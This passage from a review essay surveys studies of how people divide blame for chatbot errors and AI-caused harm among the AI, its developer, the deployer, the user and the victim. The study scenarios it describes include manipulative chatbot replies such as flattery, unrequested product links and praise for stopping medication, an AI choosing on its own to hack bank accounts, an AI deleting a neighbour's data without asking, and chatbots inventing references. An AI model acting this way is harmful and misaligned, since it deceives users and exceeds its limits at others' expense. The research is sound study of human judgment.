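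One of the 12 interviewees blamed ChatGPT itself, reasoning that they dealt "directly with ChatGPT" and with nobody else. This person did not think about anyone behind the machine, but wasn't claiming that it has a mind. About a fifth of survey respondents had held ChatGPT responsible. At that rate, two or three of the 12 interviewees would have blamed it, so the difference is too small to show that people stop blaming the machine when they have to give reasons.

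The interviewees who held users responsible mostly talked about knowledge. One compared themselves with friends who used ChatGPT for advanced tasks and concluded that there was "nothing wrong with the machine", blaming their own understanding of it instead. Another argued that people who accept the terms of service must always double-check what they read. That reasoning favors a company whose terms carry such a warning, and it is what Elish's account of the moral crumple zone would predict.

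Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts. Many blamed humans for what the AI did. Seventeen brought up people's misuse of AI, and one called this "a people problem". Another said, "The worst parts of ChatGPT are the humans behind it." Some attributed inaccurate answers to programmers' shortcomings or to users who don't think critically, and experienced users pointed to poor prompting.

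Banks then showed the interviewees invented exchanges in which a chatbot behaved badly. In one, a chatbot reveals that it has been using a person's chat history to improve itself and increase profits. Five interviewees suggested that the user should have known better. In another, the user wants help structuring a paper, and the chatbot recommends chaos and calls logical consistency "a prison". Of the 28 interviewees, 25 judged this to be bad behaviour, yet the interviewees implicated the user and the programmer less than in any other exchange. Several thought the chatbot was broken or hacked. A nonsensical reply may keep people's attention on the chatbot because it doesn't seem to serve anyone's purpose and no sensible prompt would explain it.

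Many interviewees said they would switch to a different model after that exchange, and others would have tried a different prompt. Both responses change how people rely on the model, and neither requires blaming anybody. Banks asked about "bad behavior", a phrase that encourages people to treat the AI as something that behaves, but many interviewees still talked about people.

### Blame for manipulative replies

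In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked people about manipulation rather than error. They showed 34 participants eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative chatbot reply and a neutral one. The manipulative replies included excessive flattery, unrequested Amazon product links and praise for a user who had decided to stop taking medication.

The same participants blamed different parties in different scenarios. When the chatbot's reasoning was opaque, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. When the chatbot simulated authority, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it flattered a user about their intelligence, 6 blamed the user, one of them because users "just blindly trust" the model.

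Shi and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on whether a reply looks deceptive. Participants who noticed manipulation and saw it as deceptive often attributed it to a deliberate design choice, and so to the company. When the behaviour seemed normal, they more often held the model or the user responsible. One participant thought the company had made the model manipulate people "intentionally". Another, discussing a different scenario, said that "the model itself might have bias". Because the researchers asked about both cause and blame, and participants explained their answers, readers can see how participants got from one to the other.

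Applying these numbers to honest mistakes would be risky. A chatbot that slips in links to Amazon may be earning money for someone, so participants could suspect a company of seeking profit, whereas nobody profits when a chatbot gives Alice a false reference. In the terms of Malle and colleagues' Path Model, people would ask whether somebody intended a manipulative reply, but whether somebody should and could have prevented an ordinary error. Participants also saw a neutral reply beside each manipulative one, which showed them that the chatbot could have done better, while Alice sees only the answer she gets.

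Participants' uncertainty about whom to blame probably does carry over to errors. They disagreed about how a disclaimer affects the company's responsibility, and one said that it "puts the company in a grey area". A few could not blame anyone in particular. "I don't know who to blame - it just feels wrong," one participant said. A survey that makes people choose one party would hide this uncertainty.

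### Folk theories of chatbot error

Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that experts, like lay users, hold folk theories. People who call a language model "glorified autocomplete" treat one real feature, that it learns to predict text, as a full explanation. People look for a cause before they assign blame, so a folk theory should make some parties look guiltier than others.

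In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students to give examples of hallucination and to explain how they detect it and why they think it happens. Nearly a quarter of their complaints concerned wrong or non-existent sources, perhaps because those are easy to check. Fifty-two students tried to explain the cause, nine of them with some uncertainty. Shoufan and Esmaeil did not ask whom the students blamed, so any link between an explanation and blame is an inference unless another study observed it.

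Some students imagined that the model looks up answers in a database and invents one when it finds nothing. On this theory, a false reference comes from a gap or mistake in the stored data. That suggests blaming the developer for choosing poor data. It might also suggest blaming the public, because one student thought ChatGPT learns falsehoods when "people usually jus keep repeating the wrong thing again and again". If Alice held this theory, she might think the library's catalogue is the database and blame the library. She would also expect better data to fix the problem, which Kalai and colleagues' proof contradicts.

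More students attributed hallucination to the way models generate text, and over 40% of these comments mentioned statistical prediction. This is a better account of the mechanism, but it doesn't make clear who is to blame. A user who believes it could blame the developer for offering a text predictor as a source of facts, blame themselves for trusting one, or decide that this is just what such a machine does. In the study by Shi and colleagues, one participant attributed manipulation to "the LLM's nature to respond to input" and held the model responsible, but was not judging a factual error.

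Several students thought that the model has to produce an answer whether or not it knows one. One had "never seen GPT tell me that they don't have an answer". This is close to Kalai and colleagues' explanation that the usual tests reward guessing. This view ought to lead users to blame the developer, who could train the model to admit ignorance more often, but only if they see constant answering as somebody's decision. Another student called answering the model's "purpose" without saying who had given it that purpose.

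Other students said that models hallucinate because they don't understand what they are saying. Nine of the 12 people interviewed by Zhan and colleagues gave a similar reason for excusing ChatGPT, which they said has no consciousness. That belief doesn't determine which people are to blame, and the interviewees variously blamed the engineers, the company and the user.

A smaller group of students attributed hallucination to prompts that were vague, incomplete or badly structured. Users who see errors this way might easily blame themselves, and some of the people interviewed by Banks and by Zhan and colleagues did. But a user can accept that a vague prompt caused an error and still blame the chatbot for not asking what they meant. One student connected the error to the prompt but complained about the model, which may answer by "filling in assumptions that you as the prompter have not included".

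Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5 and experience its nonsensical replies, then interviewed them. Participants with a background in computer science, or with a lot of experience of language models, interpreted the nonsense as an error, while novices interpreted it as the model acting autonomously. ChatGPT had seemed polite and soothing to participants, but after the nonsensical replies it struck them as an obscure "alien" or as a human-like being that might be hostile to humankind.

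If people blame agents for what they do on purpose, novices should blame the model more than experts do, and experts should look for whoever let the malfunction happen. Both are inferences, because Rapp and colleagues studied how people interpreted the replies, and being unsettled by a machine is different from blaming it. The result may also apply poorly to Alice's case, because ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date and a novice has little reason to see an invented article by J. Smith and R. Brown as the act of an alien mind when it looks sensible until someone searches for it.

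Some evidence suggests that what users believe caused an error matters less than these theories imply. Only six of Zhan and colleagues' 12 interviewees offered an explanation for why ChatGPT gives false answers. Their guesses included an effort to sound coherent, misread words in the prompt and errors in the training data. Five of the six held the developers responsible anyway. Six people are far too few to settle the matter, but they may have reasoned that the developers should have dealt with whatever went wrong inside ChatGPT.

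## Experiments that ask people to divide the blame

Vignette experiments can show which details of a chatbot's error lead people to blame one party rather than another, because researchers control the details of each story. A survey can record whom people blame, but it can't isolate the effect of those details. Most of the stories about AI describe harms far worse than a false reference, including bank fraud and self-harm, so the experiments are a better guide to what shifts blame than to how much blame the library should expect for giving Alice an invented article.

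### Who chose the harmful means

Carro and Lagnado gave fifty participants a story in which a man called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides on its own that the best way is to hack into bank accounts, and a bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants rated Brown's blame and the AI's blame on separate scales from 0 to 100. The average rating was 78 for the AI and 45 for Brown.

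In four further experiments, with about 160 people each, Carro and Lagnado changed who did what. The average blame ratings from the first four of the five experiments were:

| Story | Human | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sets the goal, AI chooses to hack (first experiment) | 45 | 78 | – |
| Human sets the goal, AI chooses to hack (second experiment) | 50 | 74 | – |
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 87 | 47 | – |
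| AI sets the goal and chooses to hack | 49 | 73 | – |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 87 | 57 | – |
| AI sets the goal, human chooses to hack | 94 | 26 | – |
| Human orders the hacking, developer had ignored its own test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Human sets the goal, AI chooses to hack, developer had tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Alice's request to the library's chatbot resembles Brown's original one. She wanted to find a reference, which is harmless, and she didn't choose to have one invented. If people reason about false references as they do about bank fraud, onlookers should blame the chatbot more than Alice for the invention. But Alice then put the reference in a briefing, which is probably what her manager would complain about. The experiment has no counterpart to that step, because Brown did nothing after typing his request.

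When Brown himself ordered the hacking, the ratings reversed, to 87 for Brown and 47 for the AI. Participants still rated the AI at 62 as a cause of the theft, and they thought the theft about as unlikely without the AI as without Brown, so they evidently distinguished causing the theft from being to blame for it. The wording may explain part of the reversal, though, because this version called Brown "a malicious user" and the others called him only "a user".

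It made almost no difference whether the AI chose only the means or the goal as well. In the version where it chose both, Brown merely tells the AI about some political projects that need funding, and the AI decides to seek money and influence. Participants still gave him an average blame rating of 49. Their ratings varied widely, so that average probably combines people who blamed Brown heavily with people who hardly blamed him.

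Participants also explained their ratings. In the first experiment, 26% of the explanations referred to intent or to foreseeing the outcome, 20% to autonomy and 18% to breaking a norm. These reasons resemble the factors in the Path Model of Blame, although Carro and Lagnado chose the categories before sorting the explanations.

### The same act by a human and by an AI

To test whether the earlier results came from people judging machines harshly, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave Brown an instruction and Brown did the hacking. When the AI said only "generate money quickly" and Brown chose to hack, Brown got 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same choice. For giving the vague instruction, Brown got 50 points and the AI got 26. People blamed the human more than the AI in both roles, by at least 20 points.

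When the instruction specified the hacking, Brown got a blame score of 87 whether he gave the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as having less autonomy than a person. An AI that follows an order seems to have little choice, but a person who receives a criminal order from a chatbot can refuse.

This comparison has two weaknesses. Carro and Lagnado recruited the participants for the swapped stories separately instead of randomly assigning people to stories, and this group was older, with an average age of 45 against 38. The swapped stories are also stranger, because the AI in them wants money for its own political campaign, which some readers may have found too absurd to take seriously.

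Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such double standard. Breaking a norm increased blame by about the same amount for humans and machines. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines to human moral standards when they see them as autonomous. In both sets of experiments, blame depended heavily on what the agent did. Carro and Lagnado's participants put more of the blame on whichever of the two, the AI or Brown, chose the means.

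### Adding a developer to the story

In their fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the scenario. In the version where Brown had a harmless goal, the developer had not done enough security testing, and experts said that proper tests could have predicted the failure. Participants blamed the developer most (82), followed by the AI (68) and Brown (36).

Carro and Lagnado conclude that the developer's presence reduced blame for the user but not for the AI. Brown's rating fell from 50 to 36, while the AI's fell from 74 to 68, a change small enough to be due to chance. However, a direct test found no significant difference between the two changes. The stories also differed in other ways. The one with the developer added that Brown had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which ought to increase his blame. It also left out his political campaign, and that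 omission might reduce his blame. In the first experiment, which didn't mention a campaign either, Brown's rating was 45, so the developer may account for less of the fall than the comparison suggests.

Adding a developer to the story did not reduce Brown's blame when he had ordered the hacking himself (88 with the developer, 87 without). People may accept a company's negligence as an excuse for a careless user but not for a criminal one. For false references, this suggests that learning about a developer's poor testing would reduce the blame on Alice, who asked in good faith, but not on someone who had asked the chatbot to make up a source.

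In the story with the criminal user, the developer had discovered in testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants thought this developer was better able to foresee the harm than the one that had tested too little (81 against 62), but they blamed the two about equally (78 against 82). Avoiding finding out what a model might do apparently doesn't reduce the blame a developer receives, at least from these participants.

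The fifth experiment left out the developer and split the AI into a language model, which planned the hacking, and a software tool, which carried it out. Little else about the events changed, but Brown's blame for the harmless request fell to 28. The language model got 70 and the tool 79. Because participants rated each party on a separate scale, they could blame the machines without blaming Brown less, so they seem to have considered his part smaller once the story described the machinery in more detail. A company that explains how its chatbot works, naming each component, might therefore make its users look less guilty without making itself look any better or worse.

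Carro and Lagnado say that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, since people still held humans responsible when the AI had acted autonomously. The results show that people find someone to blame, but they can't settle whether anyone deserves that blame, which was the subject of Matthias's argument.

### A mental-health chatbot

In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado used a story much closer to ordinary chatbot use. A clinician called Carol recommends a support service to a patient, who uses it and harms herself a few hours later. For about half of the 298 participants, the service was a chatbot called BeBetter, developed by a company founder called Alex. For the others, it was a telephone helpline where a man called Ben took the call and Alex was the lead trainer. Depending on the version, the chatbot or Ben was caring, followed a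 script or was uncaring. Participants rated Alex, Carol and the chatbot or Ben separately, from 0 to 100.

Participants blamed the chatbot about as much as Ben at every level of empathy. When Ben was uncaring, they blamed him much more than Alex or Carol, the people in the background, but when the chatbot was uncaring, they blamed the chatbot, Alex and Carol about equally. Overall, the parties in the chatbot story got more blame than those in the helpline story.

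In a small team of humans, the person who dealt badly with the patient received most of the blame, but when a chatbot behaved badly, people also blamed its maker and the professional who recommended it. Qiao and colleagues suggest that people see a closer link between a developer and an AI than between a trainer and a trainee. One participant wrote that the founder "should have trained the software better". Another thought that a computer program "cannot carry ANY culpability", but the average ratings show that many people disagreed.

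The blame people assigned to Carol matters for institutions that recommend chatbots they did not build. By analogy, people might blame the librarian who pointed Alice to the library's chatbot more than the Path Model's factors would suggest. But as a clinician, Carol had a duty of care towards a patient in distress, and she could have looked into the service before recommending it. A librarian who mentions a chatbot to a healthy adult has neither the same duty nor the same reason to expect harm.

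Participants also thought Ben could foresee the outcome better than the chatbot, except when both were caring. Yet they didn't blame the chatbot any less. This fits poorly with the idea that people excuse an agent that couldn't have foreseen the outcome.

Qiao and colleagues did not ask about the patient, because they considered it inappropriate in a story about self-harm, but some participants brought her up anyway. Her own actions came up in 24% of the explanations when the chatbot or Ben was caring, 10% when they followed a script and 4% when they were uncaring. People may look for a cause in the user's actions when the service seems to have done its job. They may therefore blame users when polite, fluent chatbots make errors that are hard to see, although a false reference is an obvious failure once someone has searched for it.

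### Mock jurors who cannot blame the AI

Participants in all these experiments could assign any amount of blame to the AI, but a court can't do that because an AI system is not a legal person. In an experiment reported in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues investigated what people do with the AI's share of the blame when they can't assign it to the AI. The participants, 199 Americans, acted as mock jurors in cases where a victim had lost $100,000.

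The participants first learned what counts as legally relevant fault. It is conduct that a reasonably careful party would have avoided, without which the harm would probably not have happened, and which foreseeably leads to that kind of harm. Each participant then judged two of four cases:

- A fan clones an influencer's voice using an AI tool and other software, and posts the recordings online. A scammer uses one to persuade her husband that kidnappers have taken her.
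- A man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet plan that a friend got for him. He ignores its warning to consult a doctor, adds a weekly fast on the friend's advice and ends up in hospital.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system to get feedback. The company trains the system on uploads, strangers extract passages, and the author loses a book deal.
- A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix a slow website, and it deletes a neighbouring business's records from their shared server.

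In each case one company had both developed and deployed the AI, so the experiment can't separate blame for the two roles. It had three phases:

1. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system.
2. Nguyen and colleagues explained that the AI was not a legal person and could bear no fault. Participants then divided 100% among the other three.
3. Participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money. They divided the fault again while a calculator showed what each party would pay.

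In phase 1, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Counting one judgment per participant per case, participants blamed the AI in 25% of judgments. The share was about two fifths for the leaked novel and the deleted data, but only 16% for the fake kidnapping and 10% for the diet. The researchers had written those last two cases so that the company did not contribute to the harm.

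Some jurors who blamed the AI treated it almost as an independent employee. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it some fault for repeating the novel but reasoned that "it is up to the deployer to teach it that". The fault participants assigned was at most weakly correlated with how much agency or feeling they saw in the AI systems they used daily (0.12 and 0.11).

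#### Two ways to measure blame leakage

Nguyen and colleagues use the term blame leakage for what happens when the AI's blame moves to the user or the victim and not to the deployer. They measured it in two ways. Absolute leakage compares phase 2 with a result in which the deployer takes all of the AI's share:

absolute leakage = (victim's new share − victim's old share) + (user's new share − user's old share)

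This equals the AI's old share minus whatever the deployer gained. The deployer is a natural place for the AI's blame on the view that a company answers for its AI as it would for an employee or a product. But a juror may not hold that view. Someone who thinks the user is twice as much at fault as the victim could just remove the AI and keep everyone else in proportion. Proportional leakage allows for this by first working out what each party's share would then be:

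proportional share = 100 × old share ÷ (100 − AI's old share)

proportional leakage = (victim's new share − victim's proportional share) + (user's new share − user's proportional share)

In the case of the leaked novel, three jurors, whom the paper calls P167, P099 and P033, started with identical answers: 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. Removing the AI and keeping the others in proportion would give about 11.8%, 47.1% and 41.2%. Each of them did something different in phase 2:

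| Juror | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −7.9 |
| P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 0.1 |
| P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17.1 |

P167 gave all of the AI's fault to the deployer. P099 wrote that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility" and kept the original proportions, so there is leakage by the absolute measure but practically none by the proportional one. P033 raised the victim's share by 15 points and the user's by 10, and lowered the deployer's by 10. The increases total 25 points, but the AI's share was only 15%, so P033 must have reconsidered the people involved as well as reassigning the AI's share.

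If the law simply deducted the victim's share of the fault, the novelist could claim $90,000 based on P167's answers but only $75,000 based on P033's.

#### How often blame leaked

To exclude trivial changes, Nguyen and colleagues counted an increase only if it exceeded both one percentage point and a tenth of the AI's original share. By the absolute measure, blame shifted in 71 of the 97 records that had blamed the AI (73%). It shifted to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. By the proportional measure, it shifted in 26 of 95 records (27%), excluding two in which the AI had received all the blame.

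The 73% figure matters for who ends up paying, since a victim whose share of the blame rises loses money even if the juror didn't intend that. The 27% figure is better evidence that jurors changed their minds about the people's relative blame. Most of the apparent leakage therefore came from jurors who, like P099, roughly kept their proportions or moved extra blame to the deployer. Some reasoning also counted against the company. P092, for example, argued that if a machine can't be accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

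Some of the 27% may also have simply changed their minds. The experiment had no control group that could blame the AI both times it divided the fault, so it is unknown how many jurors would have changed their proportions anyway. Nguyen and colleagues reminded jurors of their earlier answers, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation.

In all four cases the user and the victim were different people. With an ordinary chatbot error, the person who typed the question is often also the one harmed by the answer, so blame shifted to either the user or the victim would fall on that one person. It is an open question whether jurors would shift as much blame to someone who filled both roles.

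#### What jurors did when they saw the money

Phase 3 tested whether jurors adjust their findings to get a result they like. Under one American rule on fault, a victim with even 1% of the fault recovers nothing, while under another a deployer with 1% may have to pay for the user's share too. A juror who felt sorry for the victim could therefore change the outcome by shifting a few percentage points.

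Jurors moved a share of blame across a threshold in only 10 of 258 records after learning about it, compared with 3 of 131 records in which they had learned only about rules without a threshold. Across all the rules together, telling jurors the rule made a result that favoured the victim about four percentage points more likely, but the effect of each rule on its own was too small to distinguish from chance. Jurors who crossed a threshold rarely admitted why. In the case of the leaked novel, one juror raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly the 51% that would make it liable for the user's part, and justified this by assuming that the company had promised to keep uploads safe, although the story mentioned no such promise.

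Nguyen and colleagues therefore argue that careless deployers and users should be jointly liable, so that a victim could recover the whole award from whichever had money. They acknowledge that this wouldn't help where blame had shifted only to the victim, as it had in 23 of the 97 records.

#### How far the jury results carry over

The experiment also tested the Path Model's prediction that a party gets more fault if it both should and could have prevented the harm. This prediction held reasonably well. Among parties that had contributed unintentionally, the one that met more of these conditions got at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. The model did much worse at predicting equal blame, as parties that met the same conditions got shares within ten points of each other only 37% of the time.

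But the researchers had told the jurors, in one-line statements, what each party should and could have done. Jurors in the diet case, for example, read that the victim should have been careful with his own health because he had seen the AI's warning. In phase 2 they gave him 64% of the fault on average, though the researchers had designed the case to suggest about 50%. Without those statements, an onlooker might not have thought of many of these duties.

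The jurors were an unusual group, too. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken part in online studies before, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey quit partway through. Real jurors also hear evidence from both sides and argue with one another before they decide.

### Separate ratings and shares of a fixed total

Carro and Lagnado let participants give each party up to 100 points, while the mock jurors had 100 points to divide among all the parties. The same opinions can look quite different in these two formats.

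Schoenherr and Thomson (2024), in *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, asked university students to judge stories about automation failures. The students' responsibility ratings for the operators, the developers and the AI added up to more than 100%, which Schoenherr and Thomson took to mean that the students weren't being wholly rational. That conclusion follows only if responsibility comes in a fixed amount. If two people each loosen a different bolt on some scaffolding, and either loose bolt would have brought it down, both may be fully responsible. Jurors have to divide the money owed for the damage because that total is fixed.

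Carro and Lagnado's results show how much the choice can matter. Their average ratings for Brown's harmless request can be turned into shares by dividing each one by the total:

| | Rating without developer | Rating with developer | Share without developer | Share with developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 50 | 36 | 40% | 19% |
| AI | 74 | 68 | 60% | 37% |
| Developer | – | 82 | – | 44% |

Participants rated the AI almost as severely as before, but going by the shares, the developer seems to have taken over more than a third of the AI's blame. Real participants dividing 100 points might have chosen slightly different shares, but the AI's share would almost certainly have fallen. A company could cite the shares to argue that blaming developers excuses the AI, and its critics could cite the ratings to argue that it doesn't.

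A fixed total is also a problem in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). Participants judged a mistake by a bank's lending team, which paired a human employee with either an AI or a second employee. They marked a point on a single slider between the two partners. After a filing error, the employee got 65 points out of 100 when working with an AI and 54 when working with another person. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that working with AI makes people hold the human more responsible.

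The slider can't show that participants blamed the employee more when the other partner was an AI, because it only measures how they divided responsibility between the two. If they thought an AI could bear less responsibility than a human colleague, the employee's share had to rise even if they blamed the employee equally in both teams. The study's own explanation suggests this happened, since participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, and this difference statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. Rating each partner separately would have shown whether participants blamed the employee more or the AI less.

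However, even when people rate each party's blame separately, the ratings are not fully independent. Brown's blame fell when the story divided the AI into two components, and Meier and colleagues found in their third study that blaming one agent more was associated with blaming the other less.

*Blaming Humans and Machines*, a 2023 paper, reports three studies in which 1,153 people rated how much they blamed an AI system, its developer and its user on separate seven-point scales. How much people blamed the AI depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine. Participants who thought so blamed the AI about as much as they blamed the developer and the user. Unfair or more harmful decisions increased blame for the people but hardly affected blame for the machine. A middling average for an AI may therefore describe few actual participants, if some gave it no blame because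 they thought blaming a machine made no sense and others judged it as they would a person. The mock-jury experiment avoided this problem by reporting how many people blamed the AI before asking where the blame went.

### Judging a stranger's case

People seem to be easier on themselves than on strangers. In their fourth experiment, Nyilasy and colleagues compared participants who judged an employee with participants who imagined being that employee. When the employee worked with an AI, the first group gave the employee 64 points of blame and the second gave 56. When the partner was human, the figures were 55 and 45. The gap was similar in both cases, so participants don't seem to have found it much easier to shift blame from themselves to an AI than to a human.

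Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025), in *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, also compared the person involved with an observer, for decisions that a human and an AI had made together. Overall, their 321 participants tended to hold the AI more responsible, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues' participants mostly held the human more responsible. The two studies differed in their tasks and in what participants believed about the technology. Gonzalez, Amo and Smith, in *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, found that people who believed automation was perfect blamed a human analyst less and the AI more.

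Imagining a mistake is very different from making one. A participant who pictures working at a bank has no manager to face and no memory of having been in a hurry. Participants also know much more than a real user would. Carro and Lagnado's participants read that the AI had chosen to commit the crime on its own and that experts faulted the developer's tests. Alice knows only that the chatbot gave her a reference and that she can't find the article. She may never think about testing, so the developer's rating of 82 probably reflects how people react to an investigation more than how they react to an error on their own screen.

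An onlooker also does not have to decide whether to use the chatbot again. Schoenherr and Thomson found that their students' ratings of responsibility and trustworthiness did not change together, so measuring how much people blame the AI in a story is a poor substitute for measuring the effect on trust.

For some purposes, a stranger's judgment is what matters. Jurors are strangers to the case by design, and newspaper readers usually are too. Alice's manager knows her but wasn't there when she typed the question, and will probably hear about the false reference in a few sentences, which is similar to reading a vignette.

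## Experiments in which people use a failing chatbot themselves

Users whom a chatbot has failed have a motive to avoid blaming themselves that outside observers lack. Self-serving bias should therefore lead them to blame the machine or the company. Experiments only partly support this prediction. Several also had participants imagine the failure rather than experience it, and most used an app, a robot or a simple chatbot that predates today's language models.

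### Two kinds of self-blame

Alice might think she caused the false reference by asking badly, perhaps by typing only "something on mindfulness". Some of the experienced users whom Banks interviewed took this view of another person's exchange, and one said that the person "did not give clear parameters". Alice could also think the chatbot would have invented an article whatever she typed, and blame herself for trusting it without searching for the article. Some participants in the study by Shi and colleagues blamed themselves in this way and felt that they should have been more sceptical.

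These two kinds of self-blame should lead to different behaviour. Users who blame their prompt will probably just reword it, whereas those who regret not checking the answer have a reason to check next time, which is the more useful lesson when a chatbot invents references. Blaming the prompt suits the company better, because it implies that the product works for people who use it properly. Most of the experiments asked a question like "how responsible were you?", and answers to that don't show which kind of self-blame users felt.

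### A treasure hunt with an app

Jia and colleagues tested the self-serving prediction on a task that people share with a machine. They gave 31 college students a phone with an app that helped them look for three hidden treasures, and encouraged them to think of the app as an intelligent teammate. When the students came back, the researchers told them at random that they had ranked either first or 68th out of 74 treasure hunters.

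Whether students won or lost had no statistically significant effect on how much they attributed the result to the app or to themselves. The prediction was that losers would attribute it more to the app and less to themselves than winners did. Losers did attribute it less to themselves, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

The results differed by personality. Less sociable students attributed more to themselves after winning than after losing, as predicted. But they also saw less intention in the app after losing, which doesn't fit the prediction that they would blame it more. Among more sociable students, the outcome made less difference and may even have had the reverse effect. The study had only 31 students, so any comparison between personality types rests on very few people.

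The experiment's questions are a bigger problem than its sample. Students rated their agreement with "the app deliberately acted in the given way" and "I felt that I had control over the game process". Someone can feel in control and still attribute a loss to bad luck, or think that the app acted deliberately and well. The experiment therefore didn't measure whether students blamed themselves for causing a failure or for trusting the app too much, though the question about control is closer to the first. Jia and colleagues add that losing a game may have mattered too little for the students to defend themselves.

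Nyilasy and colleagues tested higher stakes, but only in imagined scenarios. In one of their experiments, 302 people imagined working at a bank where auditors held their two-member team responsible for discriminatory lending. Participants gave themselves 48 of the slider's 100 points when their partner was an AI and 41 when it was a colleague. In another experiment, about loans that customers couldn't afford, the figures were 59 and 48.

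Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that working with an AI makes people take responsibility even against their own interest. They also tested whether an AI partner makes people doubt their own worth and whether this doubt makes them more willing to admit mistakes. It apparently doesn't, since participants felt about equally threatened with either partner, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility.

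But participants may well have shown self-serving bias in the discrimination case. They put more than half of the responsibility on their partner, whether human or AI, although the story gave no reason to think the partner was more at fault. Again, we can't tell from the slider whether participants blamed themselves more or the AI less. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) found a plainly self-serving pattern, in which people attributed moral responsibility to an AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's.

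### A robot that cannot make a diagnosis

*Users taking the blame?* reports two larger experiments on customer service failures. Participants saw a picture of a humanoid robot and imagined meeting it at a doctor's surgery. These are still vignettes, but participants judged their own imagined case rather than a stranger's. In the first experiment, 325 people imagined describing their symptoms to the robot. It gave a diagnosis, said it couldn't give one, or said so and transferred them to a human doctor who gave one. The second experiment, with 249 people, used the same three outcomes for a treatment recommendation at a dermatologist's.

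Participants rated their own responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first experiment the average was 3.95 after a success and 2.61 after a failure. The second experiment also asked about the robot and the firm, which here was the dermatologist's practice:

| Outcome | User | Robot | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 3.65 | 4.63 | 4.61 |
| Failure | 2.07 | 5.03 | 5.66 |
| Failure, then transfer to a doctor | 2.79 | 4.36 | 5.04 |

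Users mostly did not blame themselves. They rated their own responsibility about a point and a half lower after a failure than after a success, which is a large difference on a seven-point scale and fits self-serving bias well. They rated the firm's responsibility a full point higher after a failure, while the robot's rating rose by too little to rule out chance. The researchers suggest that people see a robot as a representative of the firm. If the same is true of chatbots, Alice would complain about the library.

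Users who were transferred to a doctor rated their own responsibility about half a point higher in the first experiment and 0.7 points higher in the second than users who were not. The researchers interpret this as users taking back some of the blame once somebody has solved the problem. But these users got what they came for, so the higher ratings could reflect credit for a good result as much as blame for the robot's failure. The rise is also harder to interpret in the first experiment because participants barely distinguished the two kinds of failure on a question meant to check whether they had noticed the transfer (2.06 with it, 1.67 without).

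The robot came in two versions, one with a face and a friendlier greeting and the other with a plain display. People took slightly more responsibility overall with the friendly version, but after an outright failure the version made no significant difference. In the second experiment, people took more responsibility with the friendly robot when a transfer followed the failure (3.10 against 2.49). They also seem to have blamed the friendly robot less, though that result was weak, and they rated the firm the same with both versions.

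The robot said it had no answer and never gave a wrong one. Critics of chatbots often want them to do this, yet users still held the firm responsible. Because users got no answer they could trust, the experiments can't show whether people blame themselves for trusting a machine. At most, they measured self-blame for causing a failure, for instance by describing symptoms poorly.

In both experiments, people who took more responsibility were more willing to use the robot again, and in the second they were also more willing to return to the practice. The link was much weaker in the first experiment (a coefficient of 0.19) than in the second (0.59). The researchers did not vary how responsible people felt, so a general liking for robots could explain part of the link. But Weiner's theory would predict this result if people saw their own part as a temporary lapse.

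A company could therefore gain from its users' self-blame. *Online service failure, consumer attributions and expectations* (Harris, Mohr and Bernhardt, 2006) found that airline and bank customers who dealt with the company online tended to blame themselves more for failures than those who did so offline. The paper advised managers that they might therefore be able to offer less compensation or other help online, which makes commercial sense but is hard on customers. Online customers of that period did much of the work themselves, whereas a robot that greets a patient seems to be in charge. A chatbot is somewhere in between, since it does the work but the user writes the request.

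### Chatbots that customers chose and chatbots forced on them

Whom users blame also depends on whether they chose to use the chatbot. Castillo (2022), in a doctoral thesis on failed chatbot service, interviewed customers who described three situations: they had chosen to use the chatbot, the company had left them no other option, or they felt deceived. *When AI-chatbots disappoint* (Castillo, Canhoto and Said, 2024) uses 39 interviews and two experiments to compare voluntary and forced use.

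In the two experiments, 315 and 324 American participants used a chatbot programmed for the purpose, which then failed them. Half of them had to use it. The others appeared to have a choice between the chatbot and another way of contacting the company, but everyone got the chatbot. All the participants at least interacted with a machine, unlike the people who looked at pictures of a robot.

People who had to use the chatbot held the company more responsible for the failure than people who thought they had chosen the same chatbot. They were also more inclined to think that the company could have prevented the failure and that it would happen again. In Weiner's terms, they saw the cause as more controllable and more stable, which should have made them angrier and more pessimistic.

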